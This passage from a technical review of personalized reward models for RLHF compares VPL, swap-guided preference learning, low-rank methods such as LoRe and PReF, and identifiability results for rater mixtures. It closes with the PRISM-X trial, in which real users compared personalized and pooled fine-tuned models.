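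Kim and Kim (2026) retested VPL with newer language models and found almost no advantage. Their paper, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also introduces a modified method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL).

| Experiment | Rater types | Bradley–Terry | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| 2024, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
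| 2024, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| 2026, Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| 2026, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| 2026, Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 2026, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The two sets of results come from different data. For two rater types, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed or either had no preference. This left about 4,000 pairs per type, on which the two types always choose opposite responses. A model with one score per response is right about one type exactly when it is wrong about the other, so it cannot do better than 50 percent if both types are equally common. The filtering therefore held the 2024 baseline to chance. It also means that one answer would be enough, in principle, to identify a rater's type.

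Kim and Kim used 55,636 training samples for two types, or about 28,000 per type, and describe no such filter. Their single-score Bradley–Terry model reached 62.3 percent. If both types labeled the contested pairs equally often, it could do so only if at least a quarter of the test samples came from pairs on which the types did not conflict. Personalization cannot help much on those pairs, and they don't reveal the rater's type when they appear among the rater's example choices.

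The 2024 filter was weaker with four types. For each type, it removed pairs on which all four types agreed or that type had no preference, leaving about 7,500 pairs. VPL's lead was also much smaller, at eight points.

The training settings differed too. Poddar and colleagues set β to zero for UltraFeedback-P, which removed the penalty for diverging from the prior. Kim and Kim tried three small positive values but not zero. The choice of language model can also matter. On Pets, a simple dataset in which one type of rater prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers the reverse, VPL reached 99.7 percent with the 3-billion-parameter Llama but only 75.3 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one. But the 2024 results for two types of rater were similar with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-2-7B. The filter probably explains much of the difference in results, but neither paper varied the filter, the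 language model and the penalty separately.

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues also tested how VPL depends on the example choices. When they flipped 25 percent of the answers given to the encoder, VPL still beat the baselines, and longer lists of answers made it more robust. When they flipped half, the answers contained no information about the rater, and VPL did no better than Bradley–Terry. On data from only raters who valued honesty, both methods were about 77 percent accurate. With four types of rater, VPL's accuracy was only 61.5 percent, which suggests that much of its error came from failing to recognize the rater's type.

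### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim attribute VPL's weak results to posterior collapse, a known problem in models that combine an encoder with a prior. The posterior is the encoder's distribution over codes given a rater's choices. When it collapses, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every rater and the code no longer affects the reward, so the personalized model becomes a single reward model for all raters.

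Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the reward model learns to ignore the rater's code. First, a few noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a code, so the code is unreliable early in training. Second, the reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices. Once the code no longer improves predictions, the encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every rater. When Kim and Kim replaced the codes with random noise in one collapsed run, the predicted probabilities hardly changed.

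To measure collapse, they count active units, the dimensions of the code whose mean varies across raters. With μ_u for the encoder's mean in dimension u, the count is

AU = number of dimensions u for which Var(μ_u) > δ,

where the variance is taken over the test raters and δ is 0.005. They report the count as a percentage of all 1,024 dimensions, and a score of zero means complete collapse.

With four rater types, VPL had no active units with either language model at any of the three values of the penalty weight β. With two types and the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of active units was 0 percent at β = 3 × 10⁻⁷, 88 percent at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 14 percent at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A heavy penalty cannot fully explain the collapse, because it also occurred with the lightest penalty.

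Accuracy stayed between 62.0 and 62.4 percent in all three cases. Even with 88 percent of its units active, VPL did no better than Bradley–Terry. A code can vary from rater to rater without helping to predict their choices, so collapse explains the results for four types better than the results for two.

### Learning from a rater with opposite tastes

SPL relies on the fact that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair creates an imaginary rater with exactly opposite preferences. Kim and Kim gave such swapped data to VPL encoders trained on Pets. In a run that had not collapsed, the mean of the code changed sign and its variance stayed about the same. In a collapsed run, neither the mean nor the variance changed.

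SPL trains the encoder to behave like the successful run. Write μ and ℓ for the mean and log-variance of a rater's code, and μ′ and ℓ′ for those of the swapped rater. The training loss includes the term

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η is 0.1. The term is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. If the encoder ignores the choices and outputs the same nonzero mean for both raters, the first part rises to 1.

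SPL also changes how the code is produced and used. Two successive transformations, together called a flow, turn the normal distribution into a more complex one. Each transformation shifts the code using information that reverses when the choices are swapped, and stretches it using information that stays the same. The reward model then uses the code to rescale and shift the response's vector, instead of just receiving the code as an additional input.

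SPL never collapsed in the main experiments. It beat Bradley–Terry by almost five points with four rater types, but by only about one point with two. When Kim and Kim gave the 3-billion-parameter model two to four choices per rater, SPL's accuracy with four types fell to 58.1 percent, while Bradley–Terry and VPL both scored 56.9 percent.

In further tests with the 8-billion-parameter model and four types, adding only the swapped-rater loss to VPL left accuracy at 57.2 percent, with no active units. Adding only the flow raised accuracy to 59.1 percent, and adding both raised it to 62.1 percent. The flow also reached 62.1 percent without the swapped-rater loss when the code was fed to the reward model in the new way. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the flow, which itself uses the swapped data, and the extra loss is one of two changes that make the flow more effective.

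### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Low-rank reward models avoid the encoder. They borrow an idea from recommender systems, which predict a person's ratings by assuming that tastes vary along a small number of dimensions. The reward for rater i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y),

where the K functions φ are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to the rater. The name comes from linear algebra. A table of every rater's reward for every response would have a rank of at most K, however many raters it contained.

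*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the functions and weights together from many raters' comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Each rater's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. In the simplest version, the shared functions are linear layers on top of a frozen reward model. The version of PAL that blends the rewards of several prototypes has the same mathematical form, with a particular design for the shared functions.

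*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method called PReF. Its weights can be negative, so it can represent a rater who wants the opposite of what a shared function rewards. Learning the functions and weights at the same time can be unstable, because the best value of each depends on the other. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of raters' choices, which approximates the table with a few dimensions. It also penalizes large weights. This approach needs several raters to judge the same pairs, which the PRISM dataset doesn't provide, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgments to it.

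As in PAL, developers fit only the new rater's weights, using the values that make that person's choices most probable. This is a small logistic regression with a single best solution, and it doesn't require retraining the language model.

Suppose one shared function rewards brevity and another rewards friendliness. A new rater compares three pairs of responses. For each pair, the table shows how much higher response A scores than response B on each function, and how probable the rater's choice is under three possible weights for brevity. The weights for brevity and friendliness sum to one.

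| Pair | Brevity gap | Friendliness gap | Choice | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity weight 0.7 | Brevity weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | A | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | B | 73% | 55% | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | A | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| All three choices | | | | 27% | 33% | 27% |

With a brevity weight of 0.7, the reward gap for the first pair is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 69 percent. The weight that best fits all three choices is almost exactly 0.7. This rater cares more about brevity but will accept a slightly longer answer if it is much friendlier.

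If a new response scores 4 points higher than its alternative on brevity and 2 points lower on friendliness, the predicted reward gap is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2, so the rater should choose the new response 90 percent of the time. The prediction would be 73 percent with equal weights and 45 percent with a brevity weight of 0.3.

Three answers leave the weight quite uncertain, since 0.5 and 0.9 fit them nearly as well as 0.7. Asking about a pair in which A is 3 points better on both functions would not reduce this uncertainty, because the gap is 3 whatever the weight. PReF instead looks for a pair whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain given the rater's earlier answers, and generates two responses that approximate it. Unlike VPL's fixed list, the questions adapt to each person. In tests with simulated raters, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

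### How well personal weights predict choices

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM. They simulated 1,000 raters for training and another 1,000 as new raters, each with their own weighting of the scores from the dataset's ten reward models. LoRe used 45 choices from each training rater and 9 from each new rater. The table shows its accuracy for the new raters.

| Simulated raters | Bradley–Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
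|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Similar | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

LoRe was clearly the most accurate, but the test suits it unusually well because Bose and colleagues generated each rater's preferences as a weighted sum of shared scores, the same structure that LoRe assumes. On comparisons from real people, LoRe's lead over Bradley–Terry for new raters ranged from about two points on TL;DR to ten on PRISM.

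Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate 84 raters, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers. They compared three methods after a new rater had answered 5, 10 or 20 questions.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures as AUROC in one place and as win rates in another, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the values. VPL was as good as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Bose and colleagues also found that adding examples helped VPL little and barely changed its codes. A low-rank model refits its weights after every answer, whereas VPL's encoder can only apply what it learned in training.

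Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices determined the person's weights, and in the other 15 the volunteer chose between a standard answer from GPT-4o and a version personalized with those weights. The volunteers did not know about this division. They preferred the personalized answer 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent.

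This is encouraging because the shared functions came entirely from simulated raters but were still useful for real people. However, the study compared personalized answers only with the defaults. Some of the changes may have appealed to most volunteers, so also comparing them with answers personalized for someone else would have helped isolate the benefit of fitting the individual.

### Combining an encoder with shared functions

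LoRe and PReF estimate a single set of weights for each rater, even when the rater's answers are consistent with many different weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines shared functions with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder represents each rater as a normal distribution, and each shared function has its own normal distribution in the same space. A function gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the rater's. A new rater's weights come from one pass through the encoder, with no separate fitting.

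During training, the method makes less confident predictions when the functions that matter to a rater disagree. If m is the weighted average of the functions' reward gaps and v is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

In the example above, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gaps of 4 and −2, m is 2.2 and v is 7.56. The prediction falls from 90 to 75 percent, and the comparison has less influence on training.

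Lee and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM. But the variance in this formula measures how mixed a rater's weights are, not how uncertain those weights are. A rater who has consistently shown a 70–30 balance between brevity and friendliness over hundreds of choices would get the same reduced confidence as one whose 70–30 weights are a guess.

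### Other ways to describe a rater

A model can learn a vector for each user during training instead of calculating a code from a few choices. P-RLHF, by Li, Lipton and Leqi, does this. According to Poddar and colleagues, it maps information about users to learned user embeddings and conditions the reward model on them. Bose and colleagues describe a version that conditions the language model directly, using direct preference optimization. A new user must supply either information that the method can turn into an embedding or enough choices to learn one. Otherwise, the model has to treat them as a generic user. This helps explain why P-DPO, a method of this kind, did well for known raters but poorly for new ones in the tests of PAL.

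A description in ordinary language can replace the vector. Kim and Kim cite work by Nam and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to summarize users' preferences, partly because compressing rich text into one code is difficult. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) similarly uses written personas to guide a reward model. These methods need past choices or conversations to write the description. Users can read and correct a description, which they can't do with a code.

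Users could also write their own instructions, but they may not know or mention everything that affects their choices. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. Simulated judges preferred responses that followed these instructions over standard responses 61.9 percent of the time. They preferred PReF's responses 76.7 percent of the time after five choices and 80.2 percent after ten.

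In-context adaptation uses a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. Developers train one model on many raters, then give it a new rater's labeled choices and have it predict that rater's choice on another pair, without changing its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that the model needs not only the rater's choices as input but also how long the rater took to decide.

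Their proof uses a one-layer transformer that summarizes the choices as an average score, counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average is tanh(d/2), where d is the reward gap. When d quadruples from 1 to 4, the average only about doubles, from 0.46 to 0.96. The transformer can apply only a fixed linear rule to such averages, so it cannot recover the right preferences for every possible rater.

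Decision times can supply the missing information if people decide faster when they have stronger preferences. In the standard model that Sun and colleagues use, the average score divided by the average decision time is 2d, which is proportional to the reward gap, so a linear rule is enough.

Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only the one-layer model, although they describe the limit as fundamental. Logistic regression, which LoRe and PReF use for new raters, can learn how strong a preference is from how consistently a person chooses, and it doesn't have to apply a linear rule to averages.

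Using decision times improved accuracy in the experiments. On synthetic data with raters unlike those in training, accuracy rose from 69.4 to 87.5 percent with GPT-2. In a dataset of food choices by 42 people, it rose from 63.1 to 70.5 percent for new participants after 16 example choices. Neither test involved language model responses. Decision times would probably be a noisier signal there, because someone comparing two long answers spends much of the time reading.

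Sparse reward experts need only labeled choices, but they need more of them. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) start from MiCRo's router and scoring heads in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They found that the heads of such models often behave almost identically, so they add three terms to the training loss to prevent this. The first encourages the router to give most of the weight to a few heads for each prompt, the second spreads the weight evenly across heads over many prompts, and the third penalizes heads whose reward gaps are correlated.

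The researchers trained 20 heads on about 700,000 ordinary comparisons. To adapt the model to a new preference, they froze the heads and used 50 labeled pairs to update the router. They tested this on seven criteria from RPR, including humor and scientific rigor. A single reward model averaged only 45.2 percent on these criteria.

| Model | Accuracy after adaptation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture without the extra terms | 53.5% | 9.6 points |
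| MiCRo | 53.3% | 9.4 points |
| Sparse experts | 72.1% | 25.8 points |

Even five labeled pairs improved the sparse model by about 14 points. But its accuracy on ordinary comparisons was 83.8 percent, one point below the mixture without the extra terms.

These gains came from adapting to new criteria, and adapting to new people helped less. On the simulated individuals in PersonalLLM, adaptation improved the sparse model by only 2.5 points and slightly reduced the accuracy of the other two mixtures. A criterion such as humor can reverse many preferences at once, but an individual's tastes often overlap with everyone else's, which leaves less for adaptation to change.

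## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about raters

Inconsistent raters and raters who disagree with each other can produce the same split of votes. If 60 percent of the labels on a pair of responses favor A, every rater might pick A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of raters might always pick A while the other 40 percent always pick B. A researcher who has only single labels from anonymous raters cannot tell these populations apart.

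A second label from the same rater on the same comparison can help distinguish a population where every rater picks A 60 percent of the time from one where 60 percent of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the first population, if each choice is independent, a rater's two labels match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. In the second, they always match. Two labels from different raters match 52 percent of the time in both populations, so this check works only if the developer knows which labels came from the same person.

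A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The table adds two more populations with the same vote share. The last column shows A's reward minus B's, averaged across raters, if each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model.

| Population | Who picks A | Vote share for A | Same answer twice | A three times in a row | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
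| Alike | Everyone, 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 22% | 0.41 |
| Even split | Half of raters 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 70% | 38% | 0.67 |
| Strong minority | 80% of raters 75% of the time, 20% once in 1,000 | 60% | 70% | 34% | −0.50 |
| Fixed camps | 60% of raters always, 40% never | 60% | 100% | 60% | – |

### Limits of anonymous comparisons

In the strong-minority population, most raters mildly prefer A (a reward gap of 1.1), but the remaining fifth strongly prefer B (a gap of −6.9). B therefore has the higher average reward, even though A gets the same 60 percent of votes as in the other populations. Anonymous votes on this pair cannot show which response has the higher average reward.

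Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that each choice strictly follows the utilities that apply at that moment. For any deterministic algorithm that receives unlimited anonymous comparisons of every pair and outputs one utility function, there is some population whose average utilities rank the responses differently from the algorithm's output. For example, suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A by one point and 40 percent prefer B. The average utility favors A by 0.2 if the second group prefers B by one point, and favors B by 3.4 if they prefer it by ten, but the votes are identical. Knowing who cast each vote would not help here, because a rater who prefers B always picks it, whatever the size of the gap.

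Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters whose chance of choosing a response rises continuously with its reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They let the number of comparisons depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary across raters. Under this rule, no algorithm can rank responses by average reward for every population, even if it only has to beat guessing by a fixed margin.

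One of their proofs keeps the average preference for A fixed while concentrating it in fewer and fewer raters. If everyone prefers A by one point, A gets 73 percent of the votes. If 1 percent of raters prefer A by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still one point, but A's vote share falls to 50.5 percent. With one rater in 10,000 and a gap of 10,000 points, it falls to 50.005 percent. The votes come to look like coin flips, just as they would if the rare raters preferred B. An algorithm given only these votes therefore cannot reliably rank A first in one case and B first in the other.

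These are worst-case results, so a single reward model still ranks responses by average utility under the conditions described earlier. But a developer can't confirm from the anonymous votes alone that those conditions hold.

Anonymous labels also don't reveal how much raters' reward gaps vary. Shirali and colleagues prove this for M-estimators, which minimize a sum of losses, one for each comparison. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, is one such estimator. With unlimited anonymous data, the raters affect the average loss on a pair only through the vote share. The alike and even-split populations therefore lead to the same estimate, even though reward gaps vary widely in the even-split population and not at all in the alike one.

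A distributional reward model still outputs a spread of rewards for each response, but that spread depends on the model's assumptions about rewards as well as on the raters' votes.

### Linking labels from the same person

Knowing which two labels came from the same person removes part of this limitation. Let p_u be the probability that rater u picks A, and suppose each rater judges the pair twice, independently. Write J₁ for the chance that a random rater picks A both times, and J₂ for the chance of picking A and then B. Then

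J₁ = E[p_u²], J₂ = E[p_u(1 − p_u)], and J₁ + J₂ = E[p_u],

where E is the average over raters. The sum is the vote share, so the variance of p_u across raters is

Var(p_u) = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

In the even-split population, J₁ is 0.45 and J₂ is 0.15, which gives a variance of 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The variance is zero when all raters are alike and 0.24 in the population with fixed camps.

Shirali and colleagues estimate J₁ and J₂ with a separate model. Each training example contains two comparisons by one person, possibly on different prompts, and the model learns the probability that the person chose a particular response in each. The researchers enter the same pair twice to get J₁, and once in each order to get J₂. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate depends on how well the model generalizes from different pairs to repeated ones. People who are asked twice may remember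 their first answer and repeat it, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

The last step converts the variance of choice probabilities into a variance of reward gaps:

Var(reward gap) ≈ Var(p_u) / σ′(d)²,

where d is the average reward gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This comes from treating the logistic curve as a straight line around d, so it works best when raters differ little. If half the raters have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of −0.5, the formula gives 0.24, close to the true variance of 0.25. If the gaps are 3 and −3, it gives 3.3, but the true variance is 9. The formula also requires the average gap, which is itself unknown. Shirali and colleagues take it from the policy they are training and use the variance to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization.

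Two labels per rater are not always enough to tell populations apart. In both the even-split and the strong-minority populations, raters give the same answer twice 70 percent of the time, yet the average reward favors A in one and B in the other. A third label distinguishes them, because 38 percent of raters pick A all three times in the even-split population and 34 percent do in the strong-minority population. With two groups judging one pair, there are three unknowns (the size of one group and each group's chance of picking A), so estimating them requires at least three labels from the same rater. Reliably detecting the four-point difference would take several hundred raters.

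Even with unlimited labels from every rater, we cannot tell whether one person cares more than another or chooses more consistently. In a Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter β, choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. A rater with β = 1 and a gap of 2 chooses the higher-reward response 88 percent of the time, and so does a rater with β = 2 and a gap of 1. Averaging rewards across people therefore requires an assumption about their reliability, usually that it is the same for everyone.

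### Recovering two rater types from pooled votes

A developer can learn more from anonymous votes by assuming more about the population. Suppose it contains exactly two rater types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, and raters compare every pair among n responses. The unknowns are n − 1 reward gaps for each type and one mixture weight, or 2n − 1 in total. There are n(n − 1)/2 observed vote shares. With four responses, there are seven unknowns and only six vote shares, so many different mixtures fit. With five, there are nine unknowns and ten vote shares.

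Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample from earlier work that holds for any number of responses. In both populations below, the two types are equally common.

| Population and type | Reward of response 1 | Reward of response 2 | Reward of every other response |
|---|---|---|---|
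| Shared tastes, type X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared tastes, type Y | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Opposite tastes, type X | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Opposite tastes, type Y | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Every vote share is exactly 50 percent in both populations, and replacing 2 with any other number doesn't change that. The vote shares therefore can't show whether the people who like response 1 also like response 2, but labels linked by rater can. If each rater compares responses 1 and 2 separately with response 3, about 40 percent prefer both to response 3 when tastes are shared, but only about 10 percent do when tastes are opposite.

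Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases are rare for a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types when raters compare all pairs among at least five responses. The mixture is then generically identifiable, which means that the exact vote shares determine both types' relative rewards and weights, though not which type is called first, except on a set of values with measure zero. If someone drew the rewards and the weight at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of hitting one of these exceptions would be zero.

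To prove this, the researchers rewrote the equations for five responses as polynomials. They then used algebra software to solve one numerical example and found only two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types swapped. A result from algebraic geometry extends this number of solutions from one suitable example to almost all values. Each further response adds two unknown rewards, which can almost always be found from linear equations once the rest of the mixture is known.

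This theorem is compatible with the impossibility results because those results cover every possible population, while the theorem assumes exactly two types and excludes the exceptions. It also assumes exact vote shares and doesn't consider how much computation the calculation takes. Near an exception, two very different mixtures can predict almost the same votes, and telling them apart could take a very large number of labels. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of more than two types. Counting equations shows that K types would need at least 2K + 1 responses, or 21 responses and 210 pairs for ten types, though that may not be enough.

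### Why language data fall short

Language data rarely come close to meeting these conditions. If a prompt has only two responses, a two-type mixture has three unknowns and only one vote share from which to estimate them. When only one person judges the pair, as in HH-RLHF and PRISM, even the vote share is unknown.

Estimating a vote share to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 votes. Five responses to a single prompt form ten pairs, so estimating the vote share for every pair would take roughly 10,000 votes, about a quarter of all the votes in MultiPref.

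A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from many prompts at once. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that one shared reward function can predict preferences for prompts and responses that raters have never seen. If raters cared only about length, for example, thousands of different pairs would act as repeated comparisons among a few lengths. This may explain why the mixture in the coffee simulation could separate the two tastes, since every comparison concerned one feature, temperature. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so the result depends on whether the model has learned the features that divide raters. The theorem does not cover this assumption about the model.

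Fang and colleagues call Bradley–Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze." Much of the earlier theory avoided this problem by using linked data. Some of the methods Zhang and colleagues describe require several comparisons known to come from the same type of rater, and others require each person's complete ranking. Asking people to rank several responses is one way to collect linked labels, because a ranking of five responses contains at least four linked comparisons.

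### Does personalization need diverse users?

Personalized models have more information because each label comes with the rater's identity. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when such labels are enough to learn every user's favorite response, using the same structure of shared reward functions and personal weights as LoRe and PReF.

In the online version, users from a fixed group arrive at random and choose among sampled responses. A greedy learner refits the model after each choice and gives a higher sampling probability to responses it currently expects the user to like, without separate exploration. Its regret is the reward users lose when the response the model ranks first is not their real favorite. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. Without that diversity, the worst-case total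 grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner that samples each response at a rate within a constant factor of the starting model's.

To define diversity, write w_i for user i's weights and g(x, y) for the error in the shared reward functions on a prompt and response. The quantity

E[(w_i · g(x, y))²]

averages, over users, prompts and responses, the squared change in reward that the error causes. The condition applies to alternative models that have almost the right weights but recommend worse responses. For all of them, this average must stay above some positive level. It is enough that the users' weights span every dimension of the shared functions. With functions for brevity and friendliness, that fails if all users weight the two in the same proportion.

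The theorem also needs two background assumptions. First, the set of candidate models must include the true one and be compact (roughly, the set is bounded and includes its boundary), and rewards must change continuously with the parameters. Second, in every candidate model, each user's favorite response must beat all the others by at least a fixed margin.

These assumptions appear to guarantee the diversity condition by themselves. If the condition failed, there would be models with almost the right weights whose errors barely changed any user's rewards but still changed some users' top responses. The margin rules this out, since a tiny change in rewards cannot overturn a fixed lead, and compactness rules out a sequence of models that comes ever closer to doing so. The assumptions may therefore allow no case in which diversity fails, so the claim that it is necessary may have no case to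 apply to. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance also supports this, because it uses the background assumptions without the diversity condition and still shows that the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only with log(1/ε).

The theorem covers only a fixed group of users, and diversity matters more clearly for people who join later. If nobody in the training data cares about friendliness, the model cannot learn from their choices which responses are friendly. This does not hurt existing users, but the model cannot serve a new user who values friendliness.

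Kang also simulated ten users with ten-dimensional weights over 400,000 rounds. In each of three runs, most of the regret came early and the total then leveled off. All the simulated populations met the diversity condition, so the simulations don't show what happens without it. Each simulated user also averaged about 40,000 choices, whereas a PRISM participant supplies about 20 preference pairs.

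### What each kind of model needs from the data

| Model | Data needed | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Vote shares for responses against varied opponents, plus labels that fix the scale | Whether the spread comes from inconsistent raters or divided ones |
| Calibrated set of reward functions | Vote shares | Which of many equally accurate sets matches real groups |
| Mixture of rater types | Several linked labels per person, or dense votes on the same responses and a known number of types | Whether a type's choices reflect strong preferences or high reliability |
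| Personalized | Many labels per person, from people with varied tastes | The same ambiguity for each individual |

Pairwise calibration is the least demanding goal, because it only requires the set of reward functions to reproduce the votes. A developer who wants to interpret the functions as groups of people also needs to know which labels came from the same person. A mixture needs few labels from each person if it has many people to learn from, since it estimates a handful of reward functions for the whole population. A personalized model must also estimate each individual's preferences, and that estimate remains uncertain when the person has made only a few choices, however many other people the data include.

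MultiPref and HelpSteer2 provide rough vote shares, while PRISM provides multiple choices linked to the same rater. A project could collect both kinds of data by giving every rater a small shared set of pairs in addition to their own and recording a pseudonymous rater identifier with each label.

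## Tests with real people

Most of the large gains from personalized reward models come from tests with simulated raters, which apply a fixed rule to every response. Real people are less predictable and share many preferences, both of which limit how much personalization can add.

### How consistently people judge

No model can perfectly predict a rater who sometimes answers the same question differently. If a rater picks response A 80 percent of the time, two independent answers match 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 80 percent of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore somewhat above the rate at which raters give the same answer twice.

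Most preference datasets don't include repeated judgments, so researchers have to estimate this rate indirectly. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, by analogy with psychological questionnaires. The analogy relies on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different questions in a questionnaire correlate, so it doesn't translate directly into the share of choices people repeat.

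*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measurement of how consistently people judge the same conversations. People ranked four conversations with language models and then rated them on a 100-point scale. The conversation ranked first also had the highest rating in 68.8 percent of cases. Kendall's τ between the two orders averaged 0.57, which means that they agreed on nearly four pairs in five. If the rankings and ratings were equally noisy and every pair were equally hard to judge, a perfect model of each person could match either order on about 88 percent of pairs.

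The true ceiling could be higher or lower. People gave both answers within minutes, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they would be a week later. But ranking and rating are different tasks, and that could make them look less consistent.

### The PRISM-X trial

Kirk and colleagues invited participants in the PRISM dataset to return and test models trained on their own earlier choices. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 people born in 52 countries took part. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

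- **Base:** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no added preference data.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model, trained by direct preference optimization on the PRISM choices of all users together.
- **Personalized fine-tuning:** the same model, trained on the same choices with P-DPO, which learns a short sequence of vectors for each user and places it before the prompt.
- **Prompting:** a Llama model with information about the user in its instructions. Some participants got a version that used only their demographic details, and others got one that also used a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o. The researchers also varied the size of the model (8 or 70 billion parameters).

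P-DPO personalizes the policy without a separate reward model. The trial therefore tests whether personal preference data improve the responses people get, but it doesn't test the reward models from the earlier sections.

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing, which was not part of the original PRISM study. In each round, the participant wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each of the four models and chose a favorite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models appeared in random positions under neutral names. The trial produced 8,473 conversations.

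### Personalized against pooled fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues estimated win rates from the final rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized vs. pooled fine-tuning | 51% | 49–53% |
| Personalized fine-tuning vs. base | 59% | 57–60% |
| Pooled fine-tuning vs. base | 58% | 56–60% |
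| Prompting vs. base | 43% | 41–45% |
| Personalized fine-tuning vs. prompting | 65% | 63–67% |
| Pooled fine-tuning vs. prompting | 64% | 62–66% |

Training on PRISM choices clearly helped, but adapting to the individual added almost nothing to the win rate. The difference was slightly larger in participants' first choices. After seeing one response from each model, they chose the personalized model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, the base 22.0 percent and the prompted one 17.7 percent. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054).

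Pooled fine-tuning was rated 4.3 points above the base model, and personalized fine-tuning 5.8 points above it. Pooled fine-tuning therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement without any personalization. The 1.5-point gap between the two was statistically significant, but this result depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. About 7 percent of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model failed most often. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected conversations, rounds or participants, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, less than the margin of error of about 1.3 points.

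Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalized. People who ask about similar things may like similar answers, and a model can learn this from the prompts alone. If participants came back with the same interests and writing style, the pooled model could predict their preferences without data on who they were. PRISM's small amount of data per person, about 20 preference pairs, may also matter.

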